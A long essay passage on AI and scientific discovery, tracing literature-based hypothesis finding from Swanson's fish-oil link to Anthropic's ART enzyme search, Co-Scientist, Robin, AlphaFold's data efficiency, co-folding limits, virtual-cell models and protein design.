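Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that larger models of the same type would fail too. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that Einstein had too little data to find his theory by induction, the search for patterns in many examples. Einstein couldn't have deduced it either, because deduction starts from axioms, and the axioms were what he had to invent. Zahavy calls the missing step abduction, the creation of a new explanation, and considers language models "structurally incapable" of it. The history supports him about Einstein's data, but his claim about language models is less secure because no strong model has taken the test. AI has since refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told Ball that this was a real conceptual advance, in which the AI introduced some small new abstractions, though it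 also drew on published ideas. But the axioms were given in that problem, so the result doesn't show that AI can choose new axioms for physics.

Invented worlds avoid both the leaks and the shortage of old text. Researchers can make up laws of nature that appear in no book, show a modern model some observations, and see whether it finds the laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* takes this approach and tests separate steps of discovery, such as stating a regularity precisely enough for someone else to apply it. Mullainathan and his colleagues ran a related experiment with a model trained on simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law. According to Zhang, the model produced a different law of gravity for each planetary system, and every one was wrong. The data were plentiful and contained the answer, so the model failed because of its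 reasoning.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests that if AI systems found the laws of invented worlds, or rediscovered relativity without help, but still made no comparable advance in real physics, the obstacle might be that the remaining theories are too complex or that nobody can test them. Amodei thinks particle physics already has plenty of theories but too few measurements to test them. Marcela Carena, who directs the Perimeter Institute for Theoretical Physics in Canada, told Chang that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not describe nature.

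## Searching old papers and DNA databases for missed discoveries

Einstein could check his theory against Mercury's orbit because he knew of the 43-arcsecond discrepancy that astronomers had published decades earlier. Often, though, nobody knows all the facts a discovery requires. Biologists and doctors publish more than a million papers a year, and two related facts may appear in journals that share no readers. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called the result "undiscovered public knowledge", and in 1986 he showed how to look for it. If one set of papers links A to B and another links B to C, but nobody has put the two together, then a link between A and C is a new hypothesis based entirely on old publications.

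### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's C was Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small arteries of the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold and the skin turns white and numb. His B was three abnormalities that, according to papers on the syndrome, patients tended to have: thick blood, platelets (the cells that start clots) that clumped too easily, and blood vessels that narrowed too readily.

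He then looked for something that acts on all three and found fish oil, his A. Medical researchers had become interested in it because the Inuit of Greenland ate a great deal of fish and seal, had few heart attacks and bled longer than other people. These researchers reported that fish oil made blood thinner, platelets less sticky and vessels less prone to narrow. Finally, Swanson checked whether anyone had already made the connection. The heart and nutrition researchers and the Raynaud's specialists hardly ever cited each other, and he found no paper proposing fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's.

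The chain of links could have failed even if every paper in it was correct. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, perhaps because another disorder produces both, and then thinning the blood would not help the patient. The dose that thins blood might also be too small to stop an attack. Reading could rule out these possibilities only if somebody had already done the relevant experiment.

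In 1989 doctors in Albany, New York, published a trial of 32 patients. They gave them twelve capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, without telling them which, and timed how long cold took to bring on an attack. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which is not caused by another disease, the typical time on fish oil rose from about 31 minutes to about 47. The doctors could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 of these patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit, a difference Swanson had not predicted.

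The trial supports Swanson's hypothesis but does not settle it. If fish oil had no effect, a result at least as favourable as 5 of 11 against 1 of 9 would still occur by chance about one time in eight. Fish oil never became a standard treatment, and doctors still mostly prescribe drugs that relax the blood vessels directly.

Swanson's second well-known hypothesis did no better. In 1988 he found eleven indirect connections between migraine and a shortage of magnesium. Two German trials of magnesium supplements, both published in 1996, had conflicting results. In one, with 81 patients, attacks became 42% less frequent on magnesium and 16% less frequent on a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, magnesium worked no better than the placebo. These connections made the idea worth testing, but doctors couldn't tell from them whether the supplements would work.

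### Why judgement matters more than reading speed

The US National Library of Medicine sorts papers under about 30,000 subject headings, which form about 450 million pairs. A computer can list every pair that shares an intermediate topic, but almost all of those pairs are useless, because nearly everything in the body is connected to inflammation or blood pressure somehow. Swanson and the psychiatrist Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that listed the topics two sets of papers had in common and left the user to decide which were meaningful.

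The more accurately a searcher picks which pairs to test, the fewer experiments each discovery takes. Suppose a search covers a million pairs, of which 100 have a real link, and the searcher correctly keeps 90 of those. The number of experiments per discovery then depends on how many unlinked pairs the searcher keeps by mistake.

| Worthless pairs kept by mistake | Candidates to test | Real links among them | Tests per real link |
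|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 90 | 112 |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 90 | 12 |
| 0.01% | 190 | 90 | 2 |

A searcher who makes a hundredth as many mistakes therefore finds the same 90 links with about a fiftieth of the laboratory work. Better reasoning fully substitutes for thousands of measurements here. But the figure in the last column can't fall below one as long as each link needs its own test.

Programs can search papers and databases quickly, but until recently only people could tell an odd result from a dull one. Language models can now combine some of that speed with some of that judgement.

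### The repeats beside an enzyme gene

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the result of a similar search of DNA data, focused on reverse transcriptases. These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, the opposite of the usual direction in cells. Bacteria often use them to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists use them as laboratory tools.

DNA databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years, according to Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues in Anthropic's technical account, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Biologists normally search them with programs that find relatives of a known protein and sort the results by features chosen in advance, so the programs miss any unusual feature that nobody thought to include. A human expert can notice such a feature but can't look through billions of sequences.

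Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters, or groups of similar proteins (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The search used 949 agent sessions, each a copy of the model working on its own task. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours, with no human input, they collected about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and wrote up 19 systems for people to read.

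An agent found one finalist on a detour, when it was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme gene and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". According to Constantin, the agent then counted the repeats, checked whether any known system had the same pattern, and looked for earlier papers on it. Yoon and colleagues traced the recognition to particular signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

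They named the family array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. CRISPR has a similar row, which stores the short sequences that guide its enzymes to their targets, but ART has none of the cas genes that make those enzymes. Constantin notes that only a handful of known systems combine ART's features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA.

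Spotting the repeats was not hard. Programs that find repeated DNA have existed since the 1990s, and any of them would have flagged this row if someone had run it on the DNA beside these enzymes. The agent contributed by examining that DNA without being told to look for repeats, and by recognising that what it saw was unusual enough to report. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin gives more of the credit to people. In Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he describes such systems as very good at "grunt work" when experts in the field direct them, and notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

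Claude received more human direction in the analysis than in the search. According to the technical account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the search ran without human intervention, but later "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei wrote that Claude was mostly, though not entirely, responsible for finding the system.

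Human scientists did all the laboratory work. They found that the virus transcribes its row of repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs, so the repeats are active rather than debris in the genome. But some of this evidence came from data that other researchers had already published on a virus of *Staphylococcus* bacteria. In those data, these RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA fifteen minutes after infection.

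Nobody knows what ART does. Anthropic's scientists have not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on the short RNAs, and they don't know what the virus gains from the system. Nothing yet suggests that ART can edit genes. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster is for.

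The history of CRISPR mostly supports that view, but also shows that databases can help with the second part. In the early 2000s the Spanish microbiologist Francisco Mojica compared about 4,500 of the short sequences between CRISPR repeats with everything in the public databases. Only 88 resembled anything known, but about two thirds of those matched viruses or other invading DNA, and he concluded from these existing records that CRISPR was an immune system. Experimenters confirmed it in 2007 by giving bacteria new sequences from a virus and showing that the bacteria then resisted that virus. Claude or a human biologist could try similar comparisons with ART, though success would depend on whether its RNAs match anything already sequenced.

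### Who saw the repeats first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He came across them in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He says they had known about the repeats for more than a year, and he told CNN that Anthropic's result is "essentially the same finding". The team had not published any of this work, but they had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

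Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot prove the company used it. According to Recul, he thinks the search more likely relied on far more existing knowledge and human guidance than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He has stopped using Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, said many people in the field know about these systems.

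Anthropic answered that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biologists have no access to them. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the find as an autonomous discovery, but the company acknowledges that earlier studies had identified the enzyme and claims only that Claude was first to notice the repeats and the partner gene. Amodei added that a team at Stanford had earlier found a system that resembles ART in some ways.

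Most of these statements are compatible, because a team can know something for a year without publishing it and someone else can then find it independently. The two sides disagree only about whether Mestre's unpublished work reached the model. Outsiders cannot check this because his files and Anthropic's training data are both private. The agent's record of reading the DNA and counting the repeats suggests that it found them independently, but this is not conclusive, since a model that had read about the repeats might also look in the right place and describe what it saw. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before Mestre's team first described the repeats to Claude.

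If the find was independent, the dispute makes it less original but strengthens the case that the evidence was sufficient, because two groups found the same pattern in sequences already on record. The dispute also leaves the time saved uncertain. The four years can't be compared directly with the 21 hours, because Mestre's team already had the enzymes in 2022 and spent those years studying them, while Anthropic has only begun to.

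### Co-Scientist and the borrowed tails

In early 2025, José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's Co-Scientist system a question that his team had just answered in unpublished experiments. Two days later, the system gave several hypotheses, with the team's answer ranked first. Penadés wrote to Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google told him it did not.

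Co-Scientist, which Google described in *Nature* in 2026, is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models. Some agents propose hypotheses from the literature and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs and develops the winners further.

Penadés and his colleague Tiago Costa had found nearly identical stretches of DNA in the chromosomes of quite different species of bacteria, and they wanted to know how the DNA got there. These elements can carry genes for antibiotic resistance or for making people ill, and they use phages to move between bacteria. A phage particle has a head, which holds the DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages can attach to only a few kinds of bacteria. The elements reach more kinds because they build their own heads and take tails from many different phages, and each kind of tail lets them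 enter another set of bacteria.

Much of this answer was already in print. In 2023 Penadés's team published a paper showing that the elements make their own heads and steal phage tails, and Co-Scientist had that paper. Textbooks explain that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can enter. The missing step was that one element could use tails from phages of different species. Penadés told *New Scientist* that all the pieces had already been published separately and that the system put them together. This is Swanson's method with a short chain of findings. The question was also a hint, because somebody had already noticed that the spread across species needed explaining and had picked out the relevant elements.

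Still, the inference was not obvious to the people who knew most about the subject. Penadés said that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years. News reports misleadingly compared Co-Scientist's two days with the team's ten years, much of which was spent discovering the elements and proving the answer. The team had to make particles with tails from different phages and show that they delivered DNA into different species. Co-Scientist ranked its hypothesis first but could not test it. Penadés could recognise the right answer immediately only because his laboratory had already done the experiments. Co-Scientist also proposed a hypothesis his team had never considered, and they began new experiments to test it.

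Google's researchers also asked Co-Scientist for drugs that might treat liver scarring, and some of its suggestions worked in lab-grown human liver tissue. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, objected in *New Scientist* that these drugs were already well known to act against scarring. A search that ranks candidates by how well the literature supports them will tend to favour ideas that are nearly known already, which are more likely to be true but save less work.

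### Robin and a drug for the retina

Robin, a system from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, went through the cycle of reading and measuring more than once. It combines agents that search and summarise papers with one that analyses experimental data. Its developers used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old people, and FutureHouse published its account in *Nature* in 2026.

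In a healthy eye, the light-sensing cells constantly shed worn-out material, and a layer of cells behind them, the retinal pigment epithelium, swallows it. Robin proposed, based on the literature, that a drug that made the epithelium swallow more would slow the disease, along with a laboratory test of swallowing and a list of drugs to try. Everything up to this point came from existing records.

Human scientists then tested a first batch of the drugs on retinal cells in dishes. One, Y-27632, increased swallowing. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control the cell's internal skeleton. Robin analysed the results and suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. The scientists ran that experiment, and Robin found in the data that the gene for ABCA1, a pump that removes fats from cells, was more active in treated cells. This was relevant because fatty deposits build up under the retina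 in the disease. Robin then proposed more drugs, including ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. In the dish, ripasudil increased swallowing more than Y-27632 had.

Robin's developers reported that nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before. The idea was close to published work, though, because biologists had long used Y-27632 to help cultured retinal cells survive. Robin proposed ripasudil only after seeing results from the first round, so new measurements helped it choose the drug as well as test it.

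Ripasudil is already approved as a glaucoma drop, so a company that wants to try it against macular degeneration can reuse the existing data on what doses people tolerate. But swallowing by cells in a dish is only a proxy for sight. Glaucoma drops also act near the front of the eye, and this treatment would have to reach the back. Robin shortened the search for a candidate, but a trial would still have to follow patients for a long time to find out whether ripasudil preserves their vision, because the disease progresses over years.

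### What the records can settle

Generating candidates has become cheap. The ART search used 215.6 million tokens, which would cost about $2,000 to $22,000 at an assumed price of $10 to $100 per million. A laboratory could easily spend more than that finding out what one of the 19 systems does. As searches multiply, untested hypotheses will probably pile up.

Some findings can be confirmed from existing data. Anyone can confirm that a row of repeats lies beside the ART gene by looking up sequences that have already been measured, as astronomers confirmed Neptune's orbit from Lalande's old sightings. Other claims are about what something does, such as whether fish oil prevents attacks or an enzyme acts on a particular RNA, and most claims needed in medicine are of this kind. Confirming them requires a new measurement if nobody has yet recorded the relevant intervention.

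The number of unnoticed links that remain is much harder to estimate. Published successes don't show how often searches succeed, because researchers seldom publish the ones that find nothing, and the same few famous examples could come from a total of fifty or fifty thousand. Two independent searches of the same database would give a rough estimate. If each found 20 real novelties and 10 were the same, the first search would have caught half of the second's finds. If it had also caught about half of all the novelties, the total would be about 40. That figure would probably be too low, since both searches would tend to catch the most conspicuous cases and miss the same obscure ones. The overlap between Mestre's team and Claude is a single case, and it involves a conspicuous feature, ART's long row of repeats.

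The stock of existing data also grows as people add measurements. Mojica could match only 2% of his sequences because few biologists had yet sequenced the viruses that infect bacteria. Anyone who repeated his search after another decade of sequencing could match many more, which even a cleverer analyst could not have done in the same year as Mojica.

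## Proteins and cells: the same methods with different stocks of data

AI has predicted the shapes of proteins much better than the behaviour of cells, partly because researchers have too few measurements of cells, a shortage like the one that held Mojica back. They have trained related kinds of neural network for both tasks, but for proteins they had five decades of careful measurements, as well as evidence of evolution in DNA.

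A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In 1972 the chemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids should fully determine the shape. If he was right, scientists could work out the shape from the sequence and the known laws of physics, given enough computation. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) recounts Cyrus Levinthal's estimate that a typical protein could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes, far more than any computer could try. Simulating the atoms' movements is also too slow for most proteins. Measured shapes therefore partly substitute for computation that would take too long.

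### How related sequences reveal a shape

Two amino acids far apart on the chain can touch once the chain folds. Suppose position 20 has a positive charge, position 85 has a negative one, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that makes position 20 negative would push the two apart, but a second mutation that makes position 85 positive would repair the damage. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) explains that such paired changes build up over millions of years. A biologist can therefore line up versions of the protein from thousands of species, look for positions that tend to change together, and guess that they touch.

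Two positions can also be correlated without touching. Closely related species share many letters because they inherited them from the same ancestor. And if position 20 touches position 85, which touches position 140, then 20 and 140 will also tend to change together. From about 2009, researchers developed statistical methods that removed most of these indirect correlations, which let them predict contacts in proteins with many known relatives.

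Each related sequence is in effect the result of an experiment, because it shows a version of the protein that worked well enough for the organism carrying it to survive. Reading a sequence is much cheaper than measuring a protein's shape, so the databases hold billions of sequences.

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind completed in 2020, works on two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions, describing how the two are related in space. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes 48 successive blocks of the network, each of which updates each table using the other. The network also combines entries in the pair table that share a position, because if position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. A final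 stage places every amino acid in space, and the network feeds its result back through the whole process several times to refine it.

The designers made the rule about distances easy for the network to learn by having the relevant entries exchange information, rather than hard-coding the rule. This design is a form of prior knowledge, and it reduced the number of examples the network needed.

Jumper and colleagues measured how the network's accuracy depends on the number of related sequences, giving less weight to near-duplicates in the count. Accuracy fell substantially with fewer than about 30 sequences, and having more than about 100 added little. A protein with few known relatives is therefore harder to predict, no matter how many other proteins' shapes laboratories have measured.

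### The gain from a better method

DeepMind entered both versions of AlphaFold in CASP, a biennial contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction puts close to the right place, and organisers informally regard about 90 as comparable to an experiment. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 over all the proteins and 87.0 on the hardest ones. The 2018 version had scored just short of 60 on the hardest proteins, a figure reported in MobiHealthNews' *DeepMind AI's protein folding prediction achieves unprecedented accuracy*.

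The two versions of AlphaFold had nearly the same measured shapes available, all from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Senior's slides, *Deep Learning for de novo structure modelling*, show that the first version used the archive as it stood on 15 March 2018. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures released up to 30 April 2018, six weeks later. DeepMind put AlphaFold 2's training set at about 170,000 structures, while the first version learned from about 29,400 domains, the compact units that make up proteins. Most of this difference came from how DeepMind selected the data. According to *CopulaNet*, whose developers reused the first version's data, that set had one domain from each cluster of similar domains.

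AlphaFold 2 did have more sequences to compare than the 2018 version. When Jumper and colleagues removed the two databases of sequences collected from soil, seawater and similar sources, its average score in the 2020 contest fell by 6.1 points. Removing only one of them lowered the score by less than a point, because the two overlap. The 6.1-point drop is much smaller than the gain of about 27 points over the 2018 version. This comparison is rough because the two contests used different proteins, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from a better method.

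DeepMind also removed parts of the network one at a time to see which mattered. AlQuraishi (2021), a computational biologist who reviewed DeepMind's papers for the journal, writes in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* that he was shocked by how little it mattered when DeepMind removed the module that handles positions in three dimensions, even though he had already thought it less important than others seemed to. Accuracy stayed almost the same as long as the network could still process its own output again, but it fell considerably when DeepMind removed both the module and this repetition. No single trick accounts for the improvement. AlQuraishi concluded that DeepMind had relied more on ingenuity than on computing power, and that academic researchers would have needed at least five or six more years to match the system. This is one expert's guess, but it is a rare estimate of how much time better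 thinking saved while the data stayed almost the same.

DeepMind used a technique called self-distillation to train the network on sequences whose shapes nobody had measured. A trained network first predicted shapes for about 356,000 sequences. The researchers kept its most confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of the examples from these predictions and one quarter from measured structures. They also hid some of the related sequences, so that the new network had to reach the same answer from less evidence. Jumper and colleagues found that self-distillation considerably improved accuracy.

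This is consistent with the rule that processing cannot add information, because the extra sequences were real observations, and the first network had extracted information from them that the second could learn to find more easily. Repeatedly training a model on its own output can make it worse, a problem known as model collapse, but DeepMind kept the measured structures in the training data.

### How few structures would have been enough?

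In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) directly tested the need for measured structures. They rebuilt AlphaFold 2 with open code, checked that it was as accurate as the original, and then retrained it on much smaller sets of protein chains. They left out self-distillation (training on predicted structures), because predictions from a fully trained network would have included information from the rest of the archive. They scored the results with lDDT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the predicted distances between nearby atoms match the real ones.

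| Training data | Protein chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| 10% of fold types | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| 5% of fold types | about 2,000 | 0.57 |

These scores come from short training runs. A fully trained version reached 0.90, and the experiment doesn't show whether 10,000 chains would have been enough to reach that score. The network also failed to learn some rarer features of proteins in the short runs.

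When trained on 1,000 chains, the network scored slightly higher than the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest. Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that the new design is 100 times as data-efficient as the old one. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that the first version learned from more than 100,000 chains. Senior's figure of 29,400 domains would make the ratio about 30. The two scores also come from different sets of test proteins. And DeepMind chose the design by seeing what worked with the full archive, so even a network trained on 1,000 chains benefits from some of what people learned from all those structures.

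Even a factor of 30 would be one of the largest measured cases of substitution in science, but it applies only to measured shapes. All these small models still had access to the full databases of related sequences, which contain much information about shape. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that researchers had already used those sequences to predict some structures without training on any measured ones.

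The variety of the protein chains mattered more than their number. About 2,000 chains from only 5% of the known fold types gave a worse score than 1,000 chains drawn at random. The archive's size is therefore a poor guide to how much can be learned from it, and another variant of a protein that already has many adds very little.

Even a much more capable researcher probably could not have built AlphaFold around 1999, when the Protein Data Bank passed 10,000 structures. Many of those structures were variants of the same few proteins, and biologists had sequenced only a tiny fraction of the related proteins that the network compares. No computer of the time could have trained it either. By the 2010s, however, a shortage of known structures was no longer holding the field back.

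### Drugs and unfamiliar pockets

Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Since 2024, models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 have predicted the structure of the protein and drug together, which researchers call co-folding. The protein has relatives in other species, but a newly invented molecule does not, so evolution has left no record of how it would sit in the pocket. The model has to learn that from measured complexes, which are proteins with another molecule attached.

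Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff. They sorted the complexes by how closely the pocket and the molecule resembled those in the training data. They counted a prediction as successful if it put the molecule within 2 ångströms of its true position, a little more than the width of an atom, and got most of its contacts with the protein right. Apheris' *Co-Folding AI* reports that the success rate fell almost in a straight line as the resemblance decreased, to about 20% for the complexes least like the training data.

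A single average would have hidden this. The Polaris page that distributes the test, *Runs N' Poses*, divides 2,073 of the complexes into eight groups by familiarity. The most familiar group has 477 and the least familiar has 76, because chemists tend to study molecules that resemble ones they already know. A test of recent complexes therefore mostly measures performance on familiar cases, even if none of them was in the training data. With only 76 cases, a 20% success rate is also uncertain by about nine percentage points either way.

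A rate of 20% is still far better than chance, so the models have learned something general, though it isn't physics. In a separate test in 2025, Matthew Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of known proteins, in some cases filling them with bulky amino acids so that the drug could no longer fit. The models often put the drug there anyway.

Newer models score higher on several other tests. In *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, Walters found that two of them, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, also perform poorly on complexes unlike their training data. Co-folding can still be useful, as comparisons with older methods on new measurements have shown. Reviewers of *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, a study of a coronavirus protein, noted that co-folding was better at predicting how known molecules bind. Docking, an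 older technique that tries out positions for a molecule in a given pocket, was better at picking which untested molecules to try first. Co-folding also missed rare changes in the protein's shape.

Such changes are hard to predict even without a drug. Some proteins switch between two quite different folds, and the archive usually contains only one of them. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé retrained AlphaFold 2 without any alternative shapes, and it still predicted 57% of them correctly. The correct predictions mostly involved small or moderate movements, and the model consistently failed on proteins that switch folds.

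Pharmaceutical companies already have some of the missing evidence on drugs, because they have measured many thousands of complexes that they keep private. Apheris sells software that lets these companies train a shared model without showing each other their data. Apheris therefore has a commercial interest in blaming the shortage of public data, though the test results support that explanation. Training on the private complexes would show how much of the problem comes from secrecy and how much from measurements nobody has made.

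### Virtual cells

A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a cell would respond to a change. The usual task is to predict how the activity of thousands of genes shifts when someone switches one gene on or off. A good model would save a great deal of laboratory work. Human cells have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes about 200 million pairs of genes to test in each type of cell.

Biologists have plenty of data on cells, at least in quantity. They can break open a cell and count the RNA copies of its genes, and public collections contain such counts for tens of millions of cells. Several groups trained large networks on these collections, much as others had trained language models on text.

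In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple rules. One test used an experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 genes separately and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from the effects of all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other pairs. A simple rule, which used no data on pairs, added the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale. If switching on gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and switching on gene B triples it, the rule predicts that switching on both will multiply it by six. All seven models had larger errors than this rule.

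In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that was never changed in the training data. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a rule that always predicted the average effect of the other changes.

The researchers gave their linear model a description of each gene that one of the large networks had learned from undisturbed cells, and the model did only slightly better than with random numbers. It improved much more when the descriptions came from experiments that had switched off the same genes in a different type of cell. Counts from undisturbed cells show which genes tend to be active together, but two genes can be active together because a third controls both. This is the same problem as with the food supplement, and data from millions more undisturbed cells would not solve it.

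Some researchers replied that the scoring method was at fault. Suppose switching off a gene changes the activity of 50 other genes by one unit each and leaves 9,950 unchanged. A model that predicts all 50 changes perfectly but is off by 0.1 on each of the rest has a total squared error of 99.5. A rule that predicts no change has an error of only 50, so it scores better despite being useless. In a 2025 preprint, Henry Miller and colleagues gave more weight to the genes that actually change and found that deep-learning models then beat uninformative rules such as predicting the average.

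This reply only partly succeeds. Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues had also scored the models on the genes that changed most, with similar results. And the rule that adds two measured effects is informative, so beating an average is easier than beating that rule.

Measurement noise is another problem. Many changes have small effects, and biologists often have only a few dozen or a few hundred cells for each. If half of the variance in the measured effects were random error, even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the measurements at only about 0.71. A low score can therefore result from noisy data as well as from a poor model. Repeating the experiment shows how much of the error comes from noise, which no model could remove.

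The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, tried to provide better data with its Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. Its scientists switched off 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Competitors could see the results for 150 of the genes and had to predict the results for others. The contest also had the scoring problem. Some competitors found they could raise their scores by rescaling their predictions in ways that made them less realistic, and the organisers added a prize for entries that did well on a wider set of measures.

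Arc had also released its own model, State, which learned from more than 100 million cells that researchers had disturbed with drugs or genetic changes. Arc reported that State beat simple rules on large datasets. State's main task was easier in one respect, because it predicted how a new type of cell would respond to changes that researchers had already tried in other types. Still, the result fits Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues' finding that data from disturbed cells are more useful than data from undisturbed ones.

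### Following a living cell

Alex Plesa, who has spent ten years building models of how human cells age, argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* (2026) that collecting more of the same measurements will not be enough. Plesa thinks biologists need instruments that are fast, measure many things at once and leave the cell alive. Existing instruments have at most two of these properties. Glowing labels let a biologist watch proteins in a living cell in real time, but only three or four at once; beyond that, the colours start to blend. Counting RNA covers thousands of genes, but it kills the cell and takes days to produce results.

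To study change over time, biologists therefore kill a new batch of cells at each time point and compare the batches. Suppose they do this every hour and always find a certain gene active in half of the cells. Half of the cells might keep the gene on permanently, or every cell might switch it on and off every few hours, out of step with the others. Both would produce the same counts in every batch, so measuring more cells this way could not distinguish them, but following one cell for a day would.

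Plesa gives the voltage clamp as an example of what a better instrument can do. A nerve impulse is a rapid swing in the voltage across a cell's outer membrane. The clamp measures this voltage continuously and supplies the current needed to hold it at a chosen level. This current shows how many channels in the membrane are open, and when. In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used these measurements to write equations for the nerve impulse, and the equations still work. This also took a great deal of thought, including weeks of calculation by hand, but they were working from recordings of a living cell.

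Amodei expects slow experiments to limit how fast AI can advance biology. Plesa goes further and says no one can run some of the most important experiments at any price, because the instruments don't exist. He is right about questions that depend on the history of a single cell. But his title overstates the case, since more data of existing kinds could help with other questions. For example, choosing which gene a drug should target may require only the average response of many cells. So far, biologists have switched off most genes in only a few types of cell.

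The instruments have begun to improve. In 2022 researchers in Switzerland described Live-seq, which draws a tiny sample of fluid from a cell and counts the RNA in it, usually without killing the cell. The method handles cells one at a time, so it is still slow.

### Designing proteins

Designing a protein is in some ways easier than predicting how a cell will behave, because a designer can make many attempts and needs only one that works. Designers often try to make a binder, a small protein that sticks tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do.

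Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a trial with 15 targets. The company gave two of its general-purpose models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, long instructions, scientific papers and a large amount of computing power. The models chose where on each target to attach the binder, ran specialised design programs that were already public, and selected up to 30 designs per target in each run. No one guided the scientific work after the start. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound to their targets.

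Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound to their targets. Mythos Preview did best when it worked on one target at a time, with a success rate of 35%. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as typical for such projects. That comparison is loose, because other projects had different targets, and biologists had already studied most of the ones Anthropic chose. A comparison on a single target is more convincing. On RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs people had entered in an earlier competition.

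A higher success rate reduces the number of measurements needed. If 12.5% of designs work, a laboratory must make and test 23 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder. If 35% work, it needs only seven. But the rate in this trial ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target, and designers can't be sure of it in advance.

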